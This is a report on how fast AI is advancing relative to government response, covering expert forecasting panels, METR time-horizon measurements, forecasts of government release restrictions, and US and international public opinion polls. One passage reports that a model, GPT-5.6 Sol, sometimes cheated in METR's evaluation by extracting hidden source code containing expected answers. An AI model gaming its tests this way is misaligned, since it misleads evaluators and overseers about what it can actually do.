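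Their advantage doesn't help them judge how fast governments will act. An engineer who uses a model months before its release learns nothing from it about how long Congress will take to pass a bill, or whether a regulator can hire people who understand the model. The company staff who know most about this are probably those who deal with lawmakers, and they are paid to influence the outcome.

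## Have experts judged the speed of AI, and of government, correctly?

Experts have underestimated the pace of AI more often than they have overestimated it, in some cases by several years. It is too early to say how well they have judged governments, because the first deadline in their main forecast about government action has not arrived. Whether AI will outpace government depends on both forecasts. If experts are underestimating the pace of AI but are right about governments, the gap will be wider than they expect, but if they are also underestimating how quickly governments will act, the two errors could largely cancel out.

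### How LEAP collects forecasts

Many of the forecasts that can be checked against events come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Roughly once a month, panelists answer five or six questions with numbers and reasons. Depending on the question, they give either the probability of an event or three values for an uncertain quantity. The middle value is the one they think the true figure is equally likely to be above or below. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median of these middle values.

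Experts earn up to $2,000 a year for taking part, and accurate forecasters can win prizes. The institute scores them with a proper scoring rule, which rewards people for reporting what they believe. The best-known rule of this kind, the Brier score, gives a penalty of (r − o)², where r is the reported probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 70 percent chance can expect a penalty of 0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r². That is 0.21 for reporting 70 percent and 0.30 for reporting certainty, so exaggerating raises the expected penalty. ESPAI, by contrast, paid the same amount whatever people answered.

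LEAP, like many surveys, has a low response rate. The institute's lists of potential experts held about 4,000 names, and only about 280 of them, 7 percent, completed a survey. Most of the other panelists presumably joined through referrals. People with ties to effective altruism made up 28 percent of respondents but 14 percent of those invited, while staff of leading AI companies made up 8 percent of respondents and 18 percent of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both imbalances, which barely changed the results. Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as people's prior interest in AI forecasting.

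The institute settles some questions with public data and others by asking the panel again later. The second method led to a reporting error. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Panelists had actually predicted what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled the rapid scenario, which can differ from the chance of that scenario happening. Suppose a panelist gives the rapid scenario a 30 percent chance, expects 65 percent of the panel to recognize it if it happens, and expects 5 percent to choose it even if it doesn't. The panelist's answer should be 0.3 × 65 + 0.7 × 5, or 23 percent.

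After readers pointed this out in November 2025, the institute corrected the wording, but the original figure still circulates. The average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario and 28 percent to choose the slow one. These are forecasts of what a panel would say, so they are a poor comparison with Amodei's prediction of AI that beats almost all humans at almost everything.

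### Forecasts that were too slow

ESPAI has the longest record of asking researchers for dates. In the 2016 wave, they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers by about 2061. The 2022 wave put the date at 2060, almost unchanged after six years. Over the next year, around the time ChatGPT appeared, it moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047.

Researchers changed their minds, but the event hasn't happened, so the error in their forecasts can't be measured yet. The date also depends heavily on wording. When the 2023 survey asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, researchers gave an even chance by 2116, nearly seventy years later than when it asked about every task, although an occupation is only a collection of tasks. The direction of the change in forecasts is more informative than either date.

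LEAP's panelists have also raised their forecasts, on average. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the ratings that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in summer 2025 and spring 2026 for AI's likely impact by 2040. The scale runs from 1 to 10, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, though most panelists barely changed their answers.

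The spring survey also asked about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as an affordable commercial system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. According to the institute's summary, the median expert expects it by 2050. But that date assumes it arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 percent likely. Multiplying that 80 percent by the 50 percent chance implied by a 2050 median date gives about a 40 percent chance by 2050, although multiplying medians is a rough method.

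We can find errors only in forecasts whose dates have passed or whose thresholds AI has already crossed. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the institute asked how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, by 2025. Superforecasters gave this about a 2 percent chance and experts about 9 percent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

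Events with a 9 percent chance sometimes happen, so this result alone would prove little. But both groups also underestimated progress on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The superforecasters' skill at predicting politics evidently did not carry over to AI.

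The same thing happened with a set of hard programming problems in late 2025. The median expert on the LEAP panel expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of them in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent, about five years early. This seems less dramatic given a reader's comment on the results that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had therefore solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them, though none had solved more than one.

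LEAP's experts disagreed so widely about mathematics that they cannot all turn out to be right. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81 percent, and another quarter below 30 percent.

### The forecast of 3.4 hours

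LEAP's forecast of METR's time horizon shows how quickly an estimate can go out of date. The forecast used the 80 percent horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, which is stricter than the 50 percent horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that both come from a curve fitted to each model's results. If h is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is roughly 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting this to 0.8 gives an 80 percent horizon of h × 0.25^(1/β). For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the 50 percent horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes, so someone who compares a forecast of one with a measurement of the other can be wrong by a factor of five.

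LEAP asked the question between April 20 and May 11, 2026. When the survey opened, the record time horizon at 80 percent was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, 18 minutes short of the median expert's forecast. Most of the progress that experts had expected to take more than eight months had happened in under three weeks.

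METR's later headline results are for 50 percent success. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, but because that figure is for 50 percent success on a new, harder set of tasks, it doesn't measure how far off the 3.4-hour forecast was. The forecast was still almost certainly too low. METR finds that the 50 and 80 percent horizons grow at similar rates. If the 80 percent horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months after May 8, it passed 3.4 hours in about two weeks and would have reached 8 hours in about five months. Even at half that pace, it would reach 8 hours in early 2027. The median expert gave an even chance of reaching 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028.

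Underestimates of AI progress can be identified sooner than overestimates, though. A prediction that AI will reach some score by 2030 can prove too low in any month before then, but nobody can call it too high until 2030 is over. A count of errors before the deadline will therefore lean toward underestimates, even if forecasters are unbiased. The olympiad question doesn't have this problem, because its date has passed.

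### Forecasts that were too fast

Some people expected faster progress than AI made. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI soon automates its own development, included a curve for the 80 percent time horizon. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, a commenter read the curve as reaching 4 hours by the end of 2025. The record was still 1.5 hours the following April, and even Mythos fell short of 4 hours in May. Another commenter noted that AI scored 75 percent on a popular coding test when the scenario called for 85.

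ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked back at arguments for very fast progress that had seemed reasonably compelling. If they had been right, the 50 percent horizon might have reached 8 hours by August 2025, and it was a little over 2. Progress had still sped up. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days the year before.

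Company leaders have made bolder predictions. In December 2024, Elon Musk said it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Months after that date, the best model METR had measured could complete software tasks with 80 percent reliability only if they took a person about an hour and a half or less. Amodei's forecast for 2026 or 2027 still has a year left.

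Forecasters can also give up on a good estimate too soon. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, predicted a 50 percent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the January forecast. The tasks had changed by then, so the match may be partly luck, but the forecast was more accurate than Cotra expected in the spring.

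The scale may mislead people who extend a trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks get barely harder for AI as their length grows from 2 to 30 minutes, but steadily harder beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extended the early trend would have expected later gains to come more easily than they did.

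### Tests and real work

The experts' caution may have been more justified for what AI does outside tests, which is what regulators have to deal with. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Naam estimates that extrapolating METR's results to September 2026 gives an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI, which is about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that the horizon for real work grew much more slowly over the summer than the forecasts implied.

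The factor of 133 is probably too large. Naam's 26.7 hours was reconstructed from another index rather than measured by METR, and METR's own November results put even the easier 50 percent horizon at no more than 27 hours. Some real requests may also be impossible, and if more than a fifth were, no system could complete 80 percent of them. But METR's measured figure from May, 3 hours 6 minutes, is still about fifteen times as long as 12 minutes. METR's test tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while ordinary work involves colleagues, unwritten knowledge and goals that change partway through.

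Even the test results are uncertain. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50 percent horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human completion times could plausibly shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. We can therefore be fairly confident that AI is improving quickly on these tasks, but much less confident about how long a task it can handle today.

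### When will a government block a release?

Experts have made fewer forecasts about governments. The clearest comes from LEAP, which asked between May 19 and June 10, 2026, when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gives a 25 percent chance of such a restriction by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. The median superforecaster also gives 50 percent by 2030.

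An even chance that at least one of the three governments will act by 2030 implies a lower chance for any one of them. If all three were equally likely to act and decided independently, each would have about a 21 percent chance. In practice, they watch each other, so one restriction could quickly lead to a second.

Panelists who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's voluntary decision to hold back its Mythos model as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to step in. They also cited Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That power was due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later date argued that governments have less need to step in if companies hold back dangerous models themselves, as Anthropic did. They added that governments usually regulate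 how people use a product, not whether a company may publish it.

On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended access by any foreign national to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute decided that this didn't count, because the question was about a first release and Anthropic had already released both models. The rule is reasonable, since forecasters need to know in advance what they are predicting. But the suspension is still relevant to whether governments can act on a new AI system. It suggests that experts may have underestimated governments too, at least in their willingness to use powers they already have.

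The signs since then are mixed. The institute said it would watch what governments did about GPT-5.6 and related models. President Trump rejected a general slowdown in September, which makes broad limits less likely in the near future. But his administration had suspended access to particular models three months earlier, so it could still block a single release. In Europe, the Commission's new power will count only if the Commission uses it to hold back a system before its public release.

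The question also measures speed imperfectly. A panelist might predict no restriction before 2034 because they expect legislators to be slow, companies to be careful, or the systems to be safe. A government that first blocks a release in 2030 might be acting just in time or five years late.

### Less time to adapt

The same survey addresses pace more directly in its forecasts of disaster. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe if progress up to 2030 was slow or rapid. A global catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

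| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are the median expert's estimates. The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. This is some of the clearest evidence that forecasters see AI's speed relative to government as a danger in itself. They disagreed about what would happen next, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

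Nobody can check these percentages for decades, but experts' record of predicting AI's speed affects how we should read them. Suppose only the two scenarios were possible. A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance would put the risk by 2100 at 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2, or 3.6 percent. One who gives it a 50 percent chance would put the risk at 6 percent. Experts who underestimate AI's speed will therefore underestimate the overall danger, even if they are right about the danger in each scenario.

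Panelists also considered smaller disasters, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave such a disaster a 62 percent chance of happening by 2050 and, if it did happen, a 50 percent chance of coming by 2035, which implies about a 31 percent chance by 2035. The same panel gave a 50 percent chance that a major government would block a release by 2030. So these experts seem to think that a government is more likely than not to block a release before AI causes a disaster on this scale. That is more hopeful than the CFR panel's forecast, but blocking one model is much easier than keeping every court and regulator up to date, and the disaster might come from a system that nobody thought to block.

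Rapid AI progress could also make some governments authoritarian. The survey classified two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. If AI advances rapidly, the median expert sees about a 25 percent chance that at least two of the other eight will join them by 2040, because AI makes surveillance and censorship easier. An authoritarian government might respond to AI very quickly, but few people who worry about slow institutions are suggesting authoritarianism as the solution.

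The cybercrime forecasts can be checked much sooner. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025. For 2026, the median expert expects $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, those figures rise to $46 billion and $70 billion. Panelists who expected high losses argued that AI helps attackers more than defenders, who have to protect old computer systems and people who are easy to fool.

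## What does the public think about the speed of AI and the government's response?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and between two thirds and three quarters think the government has done too little to regulate it. In many other countries, people trust their government more than Americans do to handle AI. Several of these polls use random samples, which is rarely possible in surveys of experts. But hardly any asked people whether they expect government to keep up with AI.

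### Five polls on speed

Hendrix collected five national polls from 2026 with questions about the speed of AI. One came from AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago. The table gives each question in shortened form.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
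| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | Should US companies stop AI research and development, slow it down, keep the current pace or speed it up? | 55% stop or slow down |
| Quinnipiac University | September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Should US companies stop or slow down powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 77% stop or slow down |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast |
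| The Economist/YouGov | October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

The lowest and highest figures both come from polls about what companies should do. CBS and Quinnipiac interviewed adults about a week apart and offered the same four courses of action, but their results differ by 22 points. Chance can't explain a gap that large, since the polls' margins of error of 2.5 and 3.5 points give a margin on the difference of √(2.5² + 3.5²), or about 4.3 points.

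The most likely explanation for the 22-point gap is that Quinnipiac added the condition "until their safety can be evaluated", which makes stopping temporary and gives a reason for it. Thirty percent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop, compared with 12 percent of CBS's, which accounts for 18 of the 22 points. Another 47 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents and 43 percent of CBS's wanted companies to slow down. Quinnipiac also asked only about "powerful AI systems", so people who want ordinary medical software to keep improving could still say companies should stop.

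The other three polls asked people to judge the pace of AI but not to choose a remedy. Someone may think AI is moving too fast but oppose a slowdown by American companies because China might take the lead. President Trump used this argument to reject a slowdown days before the CBS poll, and it may have influenced his supporters. Fifty-four percent of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, but only 41 percent told CBS that companies should slow down or stop. The two shares were closer among Democrats, at 76 and 68 percent.

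Even the three judgments differ by up to 12 points. Fox asked about the use of AI, and did so in January, months before company leaders called for a slower pace. Its question also mentioned "about the right pace", while the Economist's mentioned only "too quickly" and "too slowly". A third of Fox's respondents chose the middle answer, compared with a fifth of the Economist's. Timing may matter less than wording, because an earlier Economist/YouGov poll, reported by Dataconomy, also found 71 percent.

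### How far wording can move the answers

Even more people support a slowdown when a question presents it as a trade-off for safety. The September release of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86 percent of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 percent were opposed.

Support for a complete halt depends heavily on what alternatives a survey offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, found that just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it is proven safe. Nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. These shares total well over 100 percent, so many respondents must have supported both. When Quinnipiac had people choose only one option, most of those who wanted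 a change preferred slowing down to stopping.

Two Fox polls a month apart show the same effect. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. In the January poll, 60 percent of voters said AI was moving too quickly. If both samples represent the same population, at least a fifth of voters wanted a careful approach but did not say the current pace was too fast.

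Majorities tend to be narrower when poll questions don't include a safety condition. More than half of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos in September that slowing AI development would be good (International Business Times, *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI*, 2026). In another September poll, half of voters said AI was moving too fast (Gold, *The public wants a say in AI development*, 2026). We can be fairly confident that more Americans want AI development to slow down than to speed up, but much less confident that three quarters would support any particular slowdown.

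### Party and age

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think AI is moving too fast, and the gap may be growing. In Fox's January poll, it was 10 points, with 64 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans saying "too quickly". By the fall, it was 22 points in AP-NORC's poll and 23 in the Economist's. The Republican share was also 54 percent in AP-NORC's poll, so its wider gap comes entirely from Democrats. By then, Democratic candidates were attacking Trump's resistance to AI regulation in the midterm campaign. But no pollster asked the same question both times, so some of the apparent change could come from wording.

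Views also differ by age. People under 30 were more worried about the speed of AI than people aged 60 or over, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which carried the Associated Press's report on the AP-NORC poll. But older voters saw more urgency in federal action. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported that 84 percent of voters aged 65 and over called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation, compared with 69 percent of those under 30. Some young people may think AI is moving too fast without expecting much help from the federal government.

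### Has the government done enough?

Brandt and Segal compared CFR's results with Quinnipiac's March poll, whose release has the same title as the September one. In the March poll (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), interviewers asked 1,397 adults whether the government was "doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not". Seventy-four percent said it was not, 13 percent said it was, and 13 percent had no opinion. The question had no separate answer for people who thought the government was doing too much.

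A similar poll that offered a middle option found a smaller majority. Between February 17 and March 20, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. According to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 65 percent said too little, 26 percent about right and 8 percent too much. Quinnipiac's figure is probably higher partly because its poll had no middle option. People who are mildly satisfied can easily choose "about the right amount", but may hesitate to say that the government is doing enough.

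The center repeated the question in June and July, and 1,241 of the same people answered again. The share who said "too little" rose to 68 percent, but the increase could be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centers in respondents' own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent, far more than chance would explain.

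Other repeated polls also show small increases. Quinnipiac's 74 percent was up from 69 percent in April 2025. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Democratic-aligned pollster Navigator Research, reports 66 percent support for more regulation in October, up six points from December 2025. So dissatisfaction was already widespread in 2025 and has probably grown a little since.

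Dissatisfaction with the government's response is also common in both parties. In the summer Annenberg survey, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little. Quinnipiac's March figures were 88 and 59 percent. In the Annenberg survey, people who use AI a lot (63 percent) were only slightly less dissatisfied than those who never use it (71 percent).

Most American voters also say that politicians don't take the risks of AI seriously enough. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from October, 57 percent of registered voters said this of the Trump administration and 54 percent said it of Congress, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (*美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待*, 2026). A third of Republicans said it of the administration. These answers reflect voters' views of politicians' priorities more than of their speed, because a government can take a risk seriously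 and still respond slowly.

### What people want from government

About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Around half said this about technological innovation, and slightly fewer about competition with China. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports little confidence in politicians' ability to deliver on these priorities. Thirty-one percent approved of how Trump was handling AI. Twenty-three percent said the Democrats would do a better job and 21 percent said the Republicans would, while 39 percent trusted neither party.

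Many people who want rules for AI have so little faith in either party that they would like someone else to write them. Gallup found that 97 percent of Americans think AI safety should be subject to rules, but only 54 percent said the US government should create rules for AI companies. A similar share said companies should develop a shared set. When Navigator Research let people pick up to three groups they would most trust to regulate AI, 48 percent chose independent experts outside government and industry. A third chose a new federal agency, and 21 percent chose AI companies.

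The public trusts companies on AI little more than it trusts politicians. Gallup (2026) reports that 27 percent of Americans trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People can therefore be disappointed with the government's response without wanting to leave AI to the industry.

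### Trust in other countries

In an Ipsos survey of 30 countries conducted in March and April 2025, Americans were the least likely to trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Only 31 percent did, compared with an average of 54 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics on AI. The share was 32 percent in Japan and 39 percent in Great Britain. It was highest in Singapore, at 81 percent, followed by Indonesia, at 76 percent.

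The ranking depends partly on wording. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, rather than responsibly. Among Americans, 44 percent expressed trust and 47 percent distrust. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* reports that the median share expressing trust was 55 percent across the 25 countries, ranging from 22 percent in Greece to 89 percent in India. In the Ipsos survey, India's share was only 65 percent. People may consider a government capable but doubt its motives, or the reverse. Neither survey's question mentioned speed.

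In a 2026 survey also reported by Stanford HAI, Ipsos and Google asked people whether it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI or to use regulation to protect industries that AI might affect. Across 21 countries, 58 percent chose innovation and 41 percent chose regulation. In Nigeria 71 percent chose innovation, while in India 54 percent chose regulation.

Americans favored innovation by 53 to 44 percent. But in a Fox poll in May, American voters said by 80 to 19 percent that AI regulation should prioritize the public interest over innovation. Protecting the public sounds more attractive than protecting industries, and innovation sounds better when the question mentions medicine. Pollsters could therefore report a majority for either side, depending on how they word the question.

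### How firm are these opinions?

AI has become a political priority for many more Americans in 2026, but it still ranks far below the cost of living. Navigator Research asked people to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on.

| Month | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% |
| August 2026 | 11% |
| September 2026 | 16% |
| October 2026 | 21% |

In October, 61 percent chose inflation and the cost of living, 44 percent jobs and the economy, and 41 percent health care. A politician who did nothing about AI would have disappointed most voters, but AI probably decided few votes.

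Many people also say they know little about AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 45 percent said they knew a great deal or a good amount, 34 percent just some, and 19 percent hardly anything. None of these polls appears to have tested what respondents knew about existing rules, so some respondents may say the government has done too little because they haven't heard what it has done.

People seem much surer that the government has done too little than about what should be done. In the first Annenberg survey, only 1 percent were unsure whether the government had done too little, but 33 percent were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. When Quinnipiac asked whether the people leading AI development represented respondents' interests, 46 percent chose "don't know enough," one of the answers offered. If pollsters offered that answer in questions about regulation,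 the majorities who say "too little" would probably shrink.

People outside the United States are uncertain too. The latest survey on trust in public institutions by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, found that most respondents were skeptical about governments' own use of AI (OECD, 2026). But so many gave neutral or "don't know" answers that the OECD suspects they lack the information or experience to judge.

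Still, individual opinions about AI show some consistency. Annenberg's researchers compared the same people's answers in the two surveys to the question about AI's likely effect on the country. The correlation was 0.64, where 1 would mean that the answers lined up perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. The center published no such figure for the question about regulation, but the overall result for that question barely changed in four months.

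### Predictions about government

Of these polls, a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,064 adults in May came closest to asking about the future of government. Two thirds thought US government policy would probably or certainly not ensure that AI is used in appropriate ways (CBS News, 2026). Majorities in every age group and at every education level were doubtful, as were most Democrats and independents, while Republicans were divided.

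This is a prediction about the quality of policy rather than its speed. Someone who expects Congress to pass a weak law next month could give the same answer as someone who expects no law for ten years. The question also set no date, so nobody can say when to judge whether the doubters were right.

A 2025 survey in all 50 states, included in Stanford HAI's report, asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. Forty-one percent expected it not to go far enough, 27 percent expected it to go too far, and about a third were unsure. Polls about what government has done so far are much more lopsided. Some people who are dissatisfied today may expect stricter rules later, though the "not sure" option probably accounts for part of the difference. Even this survey, one of the few to ask for a prediction, doesn't show how many Americans expect AI to outpace their government,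 because it asked how far regulation would go, not whether it would arrive in time.

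## Where do experts and the public differ on the same questions, and why?

AI experts expect far more good from AI than the public does, and expect it to advance faster. Yet Americans in both groups are about equally likely to worry that their government will regulate AI too little. These findings come from paired surveys, which asked experts and the public the same or closely matched questions, so wording is less likely to explain why their answers differ. No paired survey seems to have asked whether governments will keep pace with AI.

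### A wide gap on benefits and a narrow one on regulation

The most detailed comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by McClain, Kennedy and colleagues. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and, from August to October, 1,013 AI experts living in the United States.

Nobody keeps a list of AI experts, so the team made one from the authors and speakers at 21 conferences held in 2023 and 2024. These included NeurIPS, business events such as the AI in Finance Summit, and meetings on ethics, fairness and government policy. The list had 8,377 people. The team found email addresses for 7,933 of them and offered most of them $25 to take part. About 12 percent of the people on the list completed the survey. Many of the experts who responded were young, and 40 percent were students. Two thirds worked at a college or university,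 and a fifth worked at a private company.

| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
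| More concerned that government will not go far enough in regulating AI than that it will go too far | 56% | 58% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Experts and the public differ by 39 points on AI's impact on the country but by only 2 points on regulation. The margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 points, so the gap on regulation could be due to chance.

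Non-response could change the result on regulation much more easily than the result on benefits. If only 46 percent of non-respondents were worried about weak regulation, the true share among all the experts on the list would be about 47 percent, well below the public's 58. But the gap on AI's impact would disappear only if the share expecting a positive impact were about 12 percent among non-respondents, compared with 56 percent among respondents, which is hard to believe.

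Pew's report appears to misstate the share of people who were unsure about regulation. Its text gives 21 percent for experts and 16 percent for the public, but the detailed results for the public show 21 percent. Pew probably swapped the two figures in the text. If so, about 28 percent of experts were more concerned that the government would go too far, compared with 21 percent of the public. Experts would then be slightly more divided than the public, though a majority of them would still fear too little regulation.

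Many people who worry about weak regulation are not pessimistic about AI. Among experts, 56 percent expected AI to have a positive impact and 56 percent feared too little regulation, so at least 12 percent held both views. Among the public, 58 percent of adults feared too little regulation but only 35 percent expected AI's impact to be negative, so at least 23 percent feared this without expecting a negative impact overall.

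Pew asked about the extent of regulation, but the follow-up interviews came closer to addressing whether institutions can adapt. One university researcher said that members of Congress at AI hearings "don't understand it at all" and doubted that they could bring in enough experts to regulate it, but still thought regulation was very important.

### Similar worries about harm

Experts are optimistic about AI in general, but not about every use of it. In Pew's survey, 61 percent of experts and 50 percent of the public expected AI to harm elections, and just over half of each group expected it to harm the news. In both groups, 55 percent were highly concerned about biased decisions. The widest gaps were about work and the economy. For example, 73 percent of experts but only 23 percent of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs.

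The London survey of AI researchers showed a similar pattern. O'Donovan and colleagues took some questions from a 2023 survey of the British public so they could compare the two groups. Only 9 percent of the researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the public. The gap was even wider on whether AI could have a positive impact on people's lives. Thirty-six percent of the public thought it could not, compared with fewer than 1 percent of researchers.

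But when the public and the researchers chose possible harms from a list, both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. After those, the public was most concerned about worse customer service, and the researchers about people spending less time with one another. The comparison is imprecise because the researchers worked in 92 countries and answered about a year later, but O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between the researchers based in Britain and the rest.

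Some apparent disagreements come from the public's greater uncertainty. When asked about AI training data, 47 percent of academic researchers and 43 percent of industry researchers wanted companies to get explicit permission from creators, compared with 37 percent of the British public. But a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5 percent of researchers. Among people who gave an opinion, about half of the public and the academics wanted explicit permission, as did about 45 percent of industry researchers.

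Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and compared them with members of the public. They used a statistical method that groups people by overall attitude, based on similar patterns in their answers, instead of comparing answers to single questions. O'Donovan and colleagues report the results.

| Attitude to AI | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
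| Ambivalent | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Skeptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group among the scientists was "ambivalent", meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. They were twice as common as scientists with a simply positive view. Asking only whether AI will be good or bad overall does not separate these two groups, because both can answer "good". The gap between experts and the public is therefore mostly about how much good AI will do, and much less about whether it is risky.

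### Who expects faster progress?

The LEAP forecasting panel shows the clearest difference between experts and the public over how fast AI will progress. Its median expert gave an even chance that AI would manage eight-hour software tasks, with 80 percent reliability, by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median member of the public put that same even chance at 2037, though even the experts' date already looks too late.

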